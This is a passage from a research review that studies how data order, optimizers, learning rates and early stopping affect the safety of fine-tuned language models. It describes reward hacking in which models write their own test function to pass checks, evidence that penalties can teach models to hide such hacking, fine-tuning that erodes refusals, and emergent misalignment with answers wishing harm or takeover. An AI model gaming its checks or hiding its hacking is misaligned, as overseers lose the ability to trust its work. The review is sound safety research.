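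Their experiments separate the effect of order from that of the reference update better than the safety experiments do. On a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, shuffling all the pairs gave a score of 6.91 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Ordering them in three stages with a fixed reference gave 6.94, and also updating the reference gave 7.43. On a Mistral model, the three scores were 5.44, 5.36 and 5.71. So order alone did almost nothing for this score, and updating the reference produced nearly the whole gain.

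On a 13-billion-parameter model, training in hard-to-easy order scored slightly lower than the usual order, 6.98 against 7.05. Pattnaik and colleagues also found that Curri-DPO's answers to jailbreak prompts beat the starting model's 69.0% of the time, against 59.4% for DPO on the easiest pairs alone. The two methods differ in data, order and reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

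The reference update's effect on safety is harder to judge. Curri-DPO and the fixed order reduce harmful responses by nearly the same amount in the table, but Curri-DPO also orders examples from easy to hard, though more coarsely, so its whole gain could come from that order. Adding stages and reference updates to the growing pool lowers the rate by another 4 points, but no version used three stages with a fixed reference.

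However, updating the reference clearly lets the model move further. Kumar and colleagues found that the gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers on test pairs jumped at the start of each new stage and ended about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO. The ideal solution above predicts a factor of three if all the stages train on the same preferences. The stages used different pairs and training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so the rough agreement may be a coincidence. The obvious check is to run standard DPO with β = 0.033, but Kumar and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout. If the lower value made the models equally safe, a developer could lower β instead of training in stages.

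### How far the safety result extends

The full method's advantage over standard DPO grew with model size. In Qwen3 models, its harmful response rate was 1.6 points lower at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points lower at 4 billion and 29 points lower at 8 billion. The gap widened because standard DPO worked worse on the larger models, while the full method gave similar results at every size.

Each of these figures comes from a single seed, which makes them less reliable. The largest model's harmful response rate after the full method was 4.0% in the single run but averaged 13.3% over three seeds in the main experiment. The single run also used slightly more training data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

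In a repeat on a larger, noisier dataset of 45,175 pairs, again with one run per method, the curriculum lowered the rate from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. With standard DPO on the smaller, cleaned dataset, Llama's rate had been only 22.2%. The datasets differ in more than cleanliness, but for Llama the choice of data mattered far more than the curriculum.

Most developers would not start from a model without guardrails. When Kumar and colleagues applied the method to the original releases of the three models, the average harmful response rate was 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for standard DPO. The rate with standard DPO was already low, leaving little room for improvement, and they ran each version only once. All the experiments used LoRA on only two types of weight matrix, rather than full fine-tuning. They also did not fine-tune the finished models on other data,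 so it is unknown whether the models would stay safe after further training.

Outside safety, there is little evidence that sorting examples by difficulty helps in post-training. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules gave no consistent gain over random order, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems from 3% to 27% in random order and to 28% with a curriculum. *RAG-RL* (2025), which trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, also found no consistent effect of order.

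Some evidence from pretraining points the other way. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained on it again. Models trained on the shuffled data did worse than those trained on the ordered data. Ordering by difficulty can therefore matter, but a developer can't assume that it will.

### Task order and reward hacking

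In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at each task. Reordering the tasks therefore keeps the same set of prompts but changes the attempts the model learns from.

This question matters most for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a sequence of tasks that began with easily gamed ones, and found that the gaming carried over to more serious cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as evidence that models can learn a reusable habit of exploiting rewards. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the habit also spreads between quite different tasks. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want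 to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Neither result shows what happens when a developer reorders a fixed set of tasks.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested that directly in *SimHack* by training Qwen3 models on 992 programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that accepted anything. The model earned full reward if its program passed either the real tests or its own. Deng and colleagues recorded the step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

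Easy-first training reached that point earlier than many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems then pile up late in training, when correct solutions are rare and offer little competition to a hack. The training algorithm makes this plausible. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that the model makes 16 attempts:

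| Problem | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Push towards each correct solution | Push towards the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 0 | 1 | 15 | None | 3.87 |

On the hard problem, the push towards the hack is more than four times as strong, and no correct solution counteracts it.

Other experiments partly support this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi with built-in ways to cheat, and most of them cheated more as the puzzles got harder. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to hack on a simple number game hacked less often on difficult programming problems than on easier ones, probably because the hacks were harder to carry out. Difficulty can make cheating both more tempting and less feasible, so the best order may depend on the loophole.

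Deng and colleagues also looked for better orders. Real training runs are expensive, so they built a simulator that tracks the probability that the model will solve, hack or fail each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter one. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model with the same settings.

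They then used the simulator to pick four promising orders and tested them in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four simpler orders, and before that point the models solved slightly more problems honestly. These were new runs, so the improvement isn't just from picking the luckiest result. Its size is less certain because the four simpler orders included easy-first, which made their average easier to beat.

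This effect is larger than any found from order alone in DPO, but it only delays the hacking. The loophole is still there, and a developer benefits only by stopping training before the model regularly uses it. Both the simulator and the decision to stop depend on a reliable way to detect hacks. A developer who can detect them reliably could instead close the loophole or penalise the hacks. Deng and colleagues argue, however, that closing every loophole gets harder as training tasks become more complex, and that penalties can teach a model to hide its hacking.

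## Do the optimizer and the learning rate change which behaviour is learned?

The order of the data affects which gradient the model gets at each step, and the optimizer and learning rate determine how that gradient changes the weights. There is good evidence that the optimizer changes what small networks learn, but almost all the direct evidence on safety is about the learning rate.

### Three rules for the same gradient

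Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. Let W be one of these matrices, G its gradient and η the learning rate. The three main optimizers update W as follows:

- SGD: W ← W − ηG
- Adam: W ← W − ηM/(√V + ε)
- Muon: W ← W − ηPQᵀ

In Adam, M is a running average of recent gradients and V is a running average of their squares, both corrected for having started at zero. Adam divides M by the square root of V, entry by entry, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. A weight with consistently large gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently small gradients.

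Muon also averages recent gradients, but it then processes the matrix of averages as a whole. We can write any matrix M as a sum of perpendicular patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. This gives M = PΣQᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. Muon drops Σ, so every pattern in the update has strength 1. Developers use a fast approximation for this step, and usually use Adam for embeddings and other parameters outside the hidden layers.

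Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and its first gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient contains a shared pattern of strength 3, which responds to what the two inputs have in common, and a contrast pattern of strength 1, which responds to their difference.

| Optimizer | Rows of the first step, before multiplying by −η | Strength of shared pattern | Strength of contrast pattern |
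|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD uses the gradient unchanged. Adam divides M by √V, which on the first step equal the gradient and its absolute value, so only the signs remain. The resulting update is a matrix of ones, which has rank one because it contains a single pattern. This step doesn't change how the weight matrix responds to the input (1, −1). Muon's update is the identity matrix, so it learns both patterns equally fast.

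Adam's result depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same inputs and outputs by their shared part and their difference, the gradient's rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and Adam's first step is also the identity. SGD and Muon take equivalent steps in both descriptions. What Adam learns first can therefore depend on how a network represents its inputs.

### Which solution each optimizer favours

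In the two-weight model, gradient descent and sign-based descent reached different solutions with zero loss. Something similar happens in classification, where the usual loss never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger. The weights grow without limit, and the learned behaviour depends on the direction in which they grow.

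Theorems about this direction use the margin, which is the model's lowest score for a correct label on any training example after we scale the weights to size 1:

γ(θ) = min over i of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖)

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, either +1 or −1, and f is the model's output. The best direction depends on how we measure the size ‖θ‖. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend earlier results for gradient descent and linear models to a class of neural networks:

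| Optimizer | Measure of size under which it favours a large margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squared weights (ℓ2) |
| Adam | Largest single weight (ℓ∞) |
| Muon | The most that any weight matrix can stretch an input (spectral) |

For example, take a linear classifier with one training example, (2, 1), labelled +1. Gradient descent from zero grows the weights in the direction (2, 1), and sign-based descent grows them in the direction (1, 1). Both classify the example correctly. But on the new input (−2, 3), the first gives a negative score and the second a positive one, so they assign it to opposite classes.

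The theorems need strong assumptions. They cover two-class classification, trained with infinitely small steps on the whole dataset. The learning rate must shrink quickly enough, but the sum of the steps must still be infinite. Multiplying all the weights by a constant must multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant, which rules out most practical language models. The output must also change smoothly with the weights, which excludes networks with the common ReLU unit unless a further condition holds. Gronich and Vardi also assume, without proving it, that the weights settle on a direction. They show only that this direction meets the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, so its margin may not be the largest possible.

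The answer can depend on small details of the optimizer setup. Wang and colleagues (2021) found that Adam favours a large ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. Their analysis kept the constant ε, which eventually dominates Adam's denominator as the gradients shrink. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because it is usually negligible in practice. They also show that when Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains everything else, the measure of size depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. Changing that ratio can therefore change which solution training favours, as well as how fast training reaches it.

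Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones in 2,048 images, with ten seeds per optimizer. Gradient descent, the sign-based methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin under its own measure, even in ReLU networks. They leave open what this means for resistance to adversarial inputs, and the theory does not connect any of the three measures to refusal.

### Designing an optimizer for a property

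Pascanu and colleagues think researchers should design optimizers to produce solutions with the properties they want, even if training becomes slower. One of their two examples is sparsity, where most weights end up near zero. They multiply each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, so small weights hardly move unless the model has no other way to lower the loss.

The optimizer can have a large effect in the two-weight model. Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and we multiply each weight's gradient by the weight's size. With very small steps, training on the example (2, 1) with answer 5 ends near (2.42, 0.16), whereas ordinary gradient descent from the same point ends near (2, 1). The new rule ends close to (2.5, 0), the solution we got by removing the second weight, but it leaves the architecture unchanged.

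The other example is forgetting, which is more relevant to safety because fine-tuning can make a model forget to refuse harmful requests. Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, with ten seeds and the same starting weights for each optimizer. The networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy at the end because they forgot less of the earlier tasks. In another test, the network learned the digits two at a time. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, but with Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, even when the learning rate was lowered.

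They accept that a developer might be able to get the same bias by rewriting the architecture, but point out that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can't change its architecture and can still choose the optimizer. Both examples are more like thought experiments than methods ready for use, and neither involves a language model.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is an existing method designed for the kind of solution it finds rather than for speed. It looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. At each step, the computer moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

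w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

Here g is the ordinary gradient and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L at the shifted weights. Suppose two solutions both have zero loss, but at a distance d the loss rises to 50d² around the first and ½d² around the second. With ρ = 0.1, SAM in effect compares losses of 0.5 and 0.005, so it favours the second, flatter solution.

This makes SAM a borderline case of a lever outside the loss function. The stated loss is still L, but training approximately minimises the highest value of L within a distance ρ of the current weights, which is a different objective. Flatness is also hard to define. In a network that computes a·b·x, doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged but makes the loss four times as curved with respect to b.

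*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) adapts the idea to safety. Its safety loss is the loss on safe answers minus the loss on harmful ones. The method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises this safety loss, measures how the loss on the useful task changes, and uses the result to steer fine-tuning towards safer updates. It needs examples of safe and harmful answers, so any improvement could come from the extra data rather than the optimizer.

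### What Muon changes

Muon is the best test of whether the choice of optimizer matters in practice, because developers already use it for large language models. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with Adam and SGD in image classifiers and small language models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and tested the models on damaged images and on text with typos.

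| Model | Parameters | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | Accuracy on damaged images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | Accuracy on damaged images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Perplexity on text with errors | Not tested | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million | Perplexity on text with errors | Not tested | 33.6 | 31.9 |

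Ruan and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds, except for GPT-2 Medium, which they trained once with each optimizer. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it trains language models poorly.

All the optimizers had the same training budget, but the models may not have reached the same loss. Muon usually learns faster, so a Muon model might handle typing errors better only because it predicts all text better. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the optimizer changes behaviour at equal loss.

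Ruan and colleagues do compare models at equal loss in a theorem about a much simpler classifier. Its classes fall into groups (dog breeds, for example, would form one group), and each input has one feature for its group and another for its exact class. If both features are equally strong and each group has 99 classes, a model trained with sign-based descent, which stands in for Adam, separates groups 100 times as strongly as it separates classes within a group. With Muon the ratio is only 10. Muon's more even solution has a larger average margin at the same loss, at least when there are many groups and classes.

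The evidence that Muon's features transfer better to new tasks is mixed. After fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Alpaca, the smaller GPT-2 had a perplexity of 15.1 when pretrained with Muon and 16.3 when pretrained with Adam. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.6 and 0.8, so three seeds per optimizer are too few to tell whether the difference is real. For GPT-2 Medium, the gap was only 0.3.

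Ruan and colleagues link better transfer to a higher effective rank, which measures how many directions a network's activations use. In GPT-2, it averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, but in GPT-2 Medium the averages were nearly the same, at 29.7 and 28.3. Pascanu and colleagues found a lower effective rank with Shampoo and argue that this protects against forgetting. So neither a high nor a low effective rank indicates a good model in general, and effective rank would be a poor target for anyone designing an optimizer for safety.

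Robustness to damaged input is also different from alignment. A model that copes well with typing errors might recognise a misspelled harmful request and refuse it, or it might understand the request better and answer it more usefully. Ruan and colleagues measured how well models classify images and predict text, so their results don't show which of these would happen.

### Rare examples and the order of learning

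Several papers find that Muon learns rare examples better because frequent ones dominate its updates less. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon can also change the order in which a model learns the parts of a single fact. To answer "What is the capital of France?", a model has to use both the subject, France, and the relation, capital. If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often in training than each relation. A model trained with gradient descent then learns the relation first, so for a while it answers with a capital but can't pick the right one.

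In their simplified transformer with S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes longer to learn the subjects than the relations, by a factor that grows as √(S/R). With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the measured factor was about 2, which matches √(64/16). An idealised version of Muon learned subjects and relations at about the same speed. Sign-based descent learned them at the same time, at very different times or in reverse order, depending on how the model represented the words. This is the same dependence on coordinates as in the matrix example.

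Faster learning of rare material could help or harm safety. If refusals are rare in the data, Muon might learn them sooner, but the same would apply to a few poisoned examples. Dragutinović and colleagues (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that Muon can weaken the usual tendency of simple networks to learn simple features first, which in some tasks made the networks rely more on misleading features. Hubinger's argument about deception under high path dependence rests on whether a model perfects its goals before it understands its own training, so an optimizer that changes the order of learning could matter there too, although learning subjects and relations together is very different from learning goals and self-knowledge in a different order.

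### Learning rate and batch size in fine-tuning

No published experiment appears to have trained one language model with several optimizers and compared refusal, emergent misalignment or reward hacking. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues noted that research on safety after fine-tuning had generally not explored the optimizer or the learning rate. A fair comparison would start from one base model, tune the learning rate for each optimizer, use several seeds, and compare models that had learned the intended task equally well. Without these controls, a model trained with Muon might look safer only because Muon had changed it less.

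In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that fine-tuning on harmless data inevitably weakens refusal. They used AdamW throughout and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each step and so works much like a larger batch.

The table compares standard fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Dolly with the best settings found in the paper and with the paper's proposed weight-averaging method. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains disguised ones. A higher score on harmless prompts is better.

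| Model | Fine-tuning | AdvBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Best settings | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Weight averaging | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6 |
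| Phi-3 3B | Standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9 |
| Phi-3 3B | Best settings | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6 |
| Phi-3 3B | Weight averaging | 1.5% | 49.4% | 78.6 |

The best settings lowered the AdvBench rate by 11 to 50 points. Kim and colleagues report one figure per setting and no variation across seeds, but these differences are well above the rough threshold of 5.8 points for comparing two models fine-tuned from the same base. The improvement on disguised requests is smaller, and all three models did worse on harmless prompts, so part of the gain probably comes from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

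The likely explanation is that gentler settings keep the weights closer to those of the original model. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one pass takes 900 steps with batches of 16 but only about 56 with batches of 256. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in a typical step. At a rate of 0.00002, a weight can move about 0.018 in 900 steps and 0.0011 in 56.

Kim and colleagues found that models further from their starting weights tended to have higher attack success rates. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights, its refusals disappeared while its general usefulness fell only slowly. The region around the original weights where a model stays safe therefore seems narrower than the region where it stays useful. Distance doesn't fully explain the loss of safety, though, because Lu and colleagues found that DPO moved two models equally far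 but weakened refusal more in one of them.

Models trained with gentle settings might also be safer because they have learned less. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues trained such models for more passes over the data and checked their conversational ability with MT-Bench. In one comparison, a lower learning rate cut the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better MT-Bench scores. But the original chat models could already hold a conversation, so a model that had barely changed would also score well. The loss on new examples from Dolly would be a better check of how much the models had learned.

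In the most dramatic result, fine-tuning on ten examples that teach absolute obedience raised the attack success rate to 45.8%, and the best settings brought it down to zero. The same doubt applies here, since the model may not have learned the ten examples with those settings.

The learning rate mattered in other experiments too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. Smaller learning rates did less damage to safety, and at 0.00001 the riskiest subset led to an attack success rate of only 13.9%. The subsets ranked in the same order at every rate, so in this experiment the data still determined which subset produced the least safe model.

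The effect of batch size is less consistent. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless-looking examples selected to damage safety. Harmfulness levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005 and peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20, so a developer can't assume that a larger batch size always makes fine-tuning safer.

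The learning rate can also determine whether another safety measure works. *AsFT* (2025) tested two defences that add safety data to fine-tuning and found that they worked only within a narrow range of learning rates. A defence tested at one learning rate may therefore fail if a user picks a higher one.

Using the right values for these settings takes no extra resources, but finding them takes many training runs. Changing the dataset can have a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from the ORCA instruction dataset instead of Dolly, the attack success rate was zero without any special settings.

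### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues proposed weight averaging to avoid the search for good settings. They keep a running average A of the weights θ during fine-tuning:

A ← βA + (1 − β)θ

The average starts at the original model's weights, which is supposed to preserve that model's refusals. On Llama-2, the attack success rate was 10.2% with β = 0.01, 2.7% with β = 0.25 and zero with β = 0.4, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.3 at β = 0.25 to 3.3 at β = 0.4. Updating the average every ten steps instead of every step raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 12.7%.

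This formula does not explain such large effects. With β = 0.25, the original weights make up only about one millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average stays very close to the fine-tuned weights. If training continued from the average each time, the averaging would only shorten every step by a quarter.

The results would make more sense if the procedure kept mixing in the original weights throughout training. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler version of this by blending the original model into a fully fine-tuned one. The attack success rate fell as the original model's share increased, while usefulness stayed fairly steady.

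Averaging the weights along the training path is a strict lever, but repeatedly pulling the weights back to the original model is borderline, because it acts like a penalty on distance from that model. If that is where the benefit comes from, a developer could add the penalty to the loss directly and choose its strength. Kim and colleagues tried an L2 penalty, which lowered the attack success rate only from 16.0% to 14.4%, while gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each step, lowered it to 9.6%.

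## Can stopping training early keep the skill and avoid the misalignment?

A low learning rate seems to protect a model's refusals by keeping its weights close to where they started. Stopping a run early has the same effect, but a model whose weights have barely changed has also learned little. Early stopping is useful for safety only if the model learns the intended skill before the unwanted behaviour.

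### Fast and slow directions

Near its lowest point, a loss function often resembles a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let λ be the curvature in one of these directions. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η covers a fraction ηλ of the distance still to go in that direction. After t steps, the model has therefore learned the share

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

With a learning rate of η = 0.5, after t = 10 steps the model has learned 99.9% of a steep direction with λ = 1, but only 4.9% of a shallow one with λ = 0.01. If the steep direction holds a coding skill and the shallow one a habit of giving malicious answers, a developer who stops anywhere from step 4 to step 21 gets more than 90% of the skill and less than 10% of the habit. If the habit is steep and the skill shallow, no stopping point gives most of the skill without the habit, because the model needs 460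 steps to learn 90% of the skill and has learned nearly all of the habit by step 10. If both are equally steep, the model learns them at the same rate.

An L2 penalty also favours steep directions. In linear regression, where this method is called ridge regression, a penalty of strength μ limits the model to learning a share λ/(λ + μ) of each direction, however long training lasts. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* matches the two methods by setting μ = 1/(ηt), which is 0.2 here. Ridge regression then learns 83.3% of the steep direction and 4.8% of the shallow one, so early stopping separates them more sharply in this example. The paper proves that, with infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution.

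According to *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, combining early stopping with a ridge penalty brings no further benefit once the penalty is strong enough.

When the steps are small, the share learned depends almost entirely on ηt, the learning rate times the number of steps, so training for the full number of steps at 3% of the usual learning rate is much like stopping after 3% of the run. Developers who fine-tune through a company's interface and can't stop the run themselves can lower the learning rate instead.

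In a real network, the curvature changes during training, and nobody knows in advance which directions produce the skill and which produce the harm. We therefore need experiments to find out whether there is a good time to stop.

### What emergent misalignment looks like

Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

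Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. So training on insecure code caused misalignment only when the user in the training data had not asked for it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The average alignment score was 66% instead of 98% on the question asking for the model's wish, but 95% instead of 97% on the one where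 a user complained of boredom. The model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test would not have detected the problem.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training rather than creating something new. The evidence comes from three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base version and the one fine-tuned on insecure code assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to an answer about killing dangerous humans, while the aligned version assigned it a much lower one. If this account is right, stopping early would work by ending training before the earlier alignment erodes.

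Giordani also compared the gradients from the insecure examples with those from the teaching version, which has identical answers. The two sets of gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. However, Giordani first subtracted the average gradient, which tends to make any two groups that differ look opposed. The comparison shows that the user's stated purpose changes what the model learns, but it is weaker evidence that the two kinds of data push the model in opposite directions.

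### Insecure code: the skill comes first

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of early stopping against emergent misalignment. Besides GPT-4o, they fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using LoRA and one pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code and repeated nearly all the runs with another seed.

The test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do.

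Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others with one seed. For the seven misaligned runs, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly, and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Share of the skill learned | Last safe step (of about 40) |
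|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 98.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 93.3% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 75.1% | 12 |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at that point kept at least 90% of the skill. But the right stopping point varies a great deal. Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed and already misaligned by then with the other. A developer therefore can't find a good stopping point once and reuse it, even for the same model and data.

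The seed also determined whether early stopping worked in a second test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Thirteen runs became less truthful, and early stopping prevented this in 11 of them while keeping 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 5.9% of the skill at its last safe checkpoint, and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none. With the other seed, each model had a safe checkpoint with more than 90% of the skill.

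OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead of stopping training early. The gap between the insecure and secure copies shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

### Bad advice: the harm comes early

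The results were much worse with medical data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became broadly misaligned. At the last safe checkpoint, the training loss had on average completed only 38.6% of its fall, and one model had no safe checkpoint. No model reached 90% of the fall while still aligned.

According to the paper's summary, early stopping worked in 67% of medical cases. This figure covers only untruthfulness and means that four of six models had a checkpoint that was still truthful after at least 90% of the fall in loss. A seventh model also became less truthful and had no safe checkpoint, and including it lowers the success rate to 57%, or four in seven.

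Schreiber and Goldstein think early stopping can't separate the skill from the misalignment in medical advice because the task is too close to what the test measures. A model that learns to endanger patients will score badly on questions about harm and human safety, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour rather than a side effect. The format of the data could matter too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), switching examples between an advice format and a coding format significantly altered the misalignment rate, even though the content stayed the same.

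In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also saw misalignment jump soon after they began fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on several kinds of data, including insecure code and bad medical, financial and car-repair advice. In most cases, the lower the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became.

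They also tested whether a different learning rate schedule could produce a better-aligned model. They trained one of the Qwen models on financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles, then looked for any run that was better aligned than another despite having a lower loss. With 24 test questions about harm, the largest such advantage was 14.4 points out of 100. With all 320 questions, it was only 1.5 points, so the larger gap was mostly due to chance in which questions were used.

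This was a direct test of whether a strict lever can produce a safer model at the same loss, and here it could not. But the test covered only one model and one dataset, and the training curves of the different schedules ended up very close together. A more drastic change of optimizer or starting point might still produce a different result.

### Do the findings conflict?

Misalignment can rise steadily as the loss falls even if the model learns most of the skill first. Suppose the model in the bowl example starts equally far from the solution in both directions. After ten steps it has learned 99.9% of the skill, and the loss has fallen by 99.1%. Another 1,000 steps remove nearly all of the remaining 0.9% of the loss and raise the learned share of the malicious habit from 5% to more than 99%. A graph of misalignment against loss would show a steady trade-off, as Zhang and colleagues found,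 while a graph against skill would show a long stretch of learning with little misalignment, as Schreiber and Goldstein found for code.

The two papers also agree on medical and financial advice, where their data are most alike. Neither found a way for a model to learn most of the training data and stay aligned. Early stopping is still subject to the trade-off between loss and alignment. It works on insecure code because a model can write insecure code almost perfectly without reaching the lowest possible loss.

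The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and report a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. But Betley and colleagues found one of their strongest effects in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, which Schreiber and Goldstein did not test. The correlation comes from only 13 models, so a few large ones could account for all of it. Small models aren't necessarily safe, since training on reckless medical advice misaligned even the 4-billion-parameter model.

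*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why a model trained on narrow data picks up a broad habit. It compares a model that is misaligned everywhere (the general solution) with one that misbehaves only in the training domain. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one survives small disturbances.

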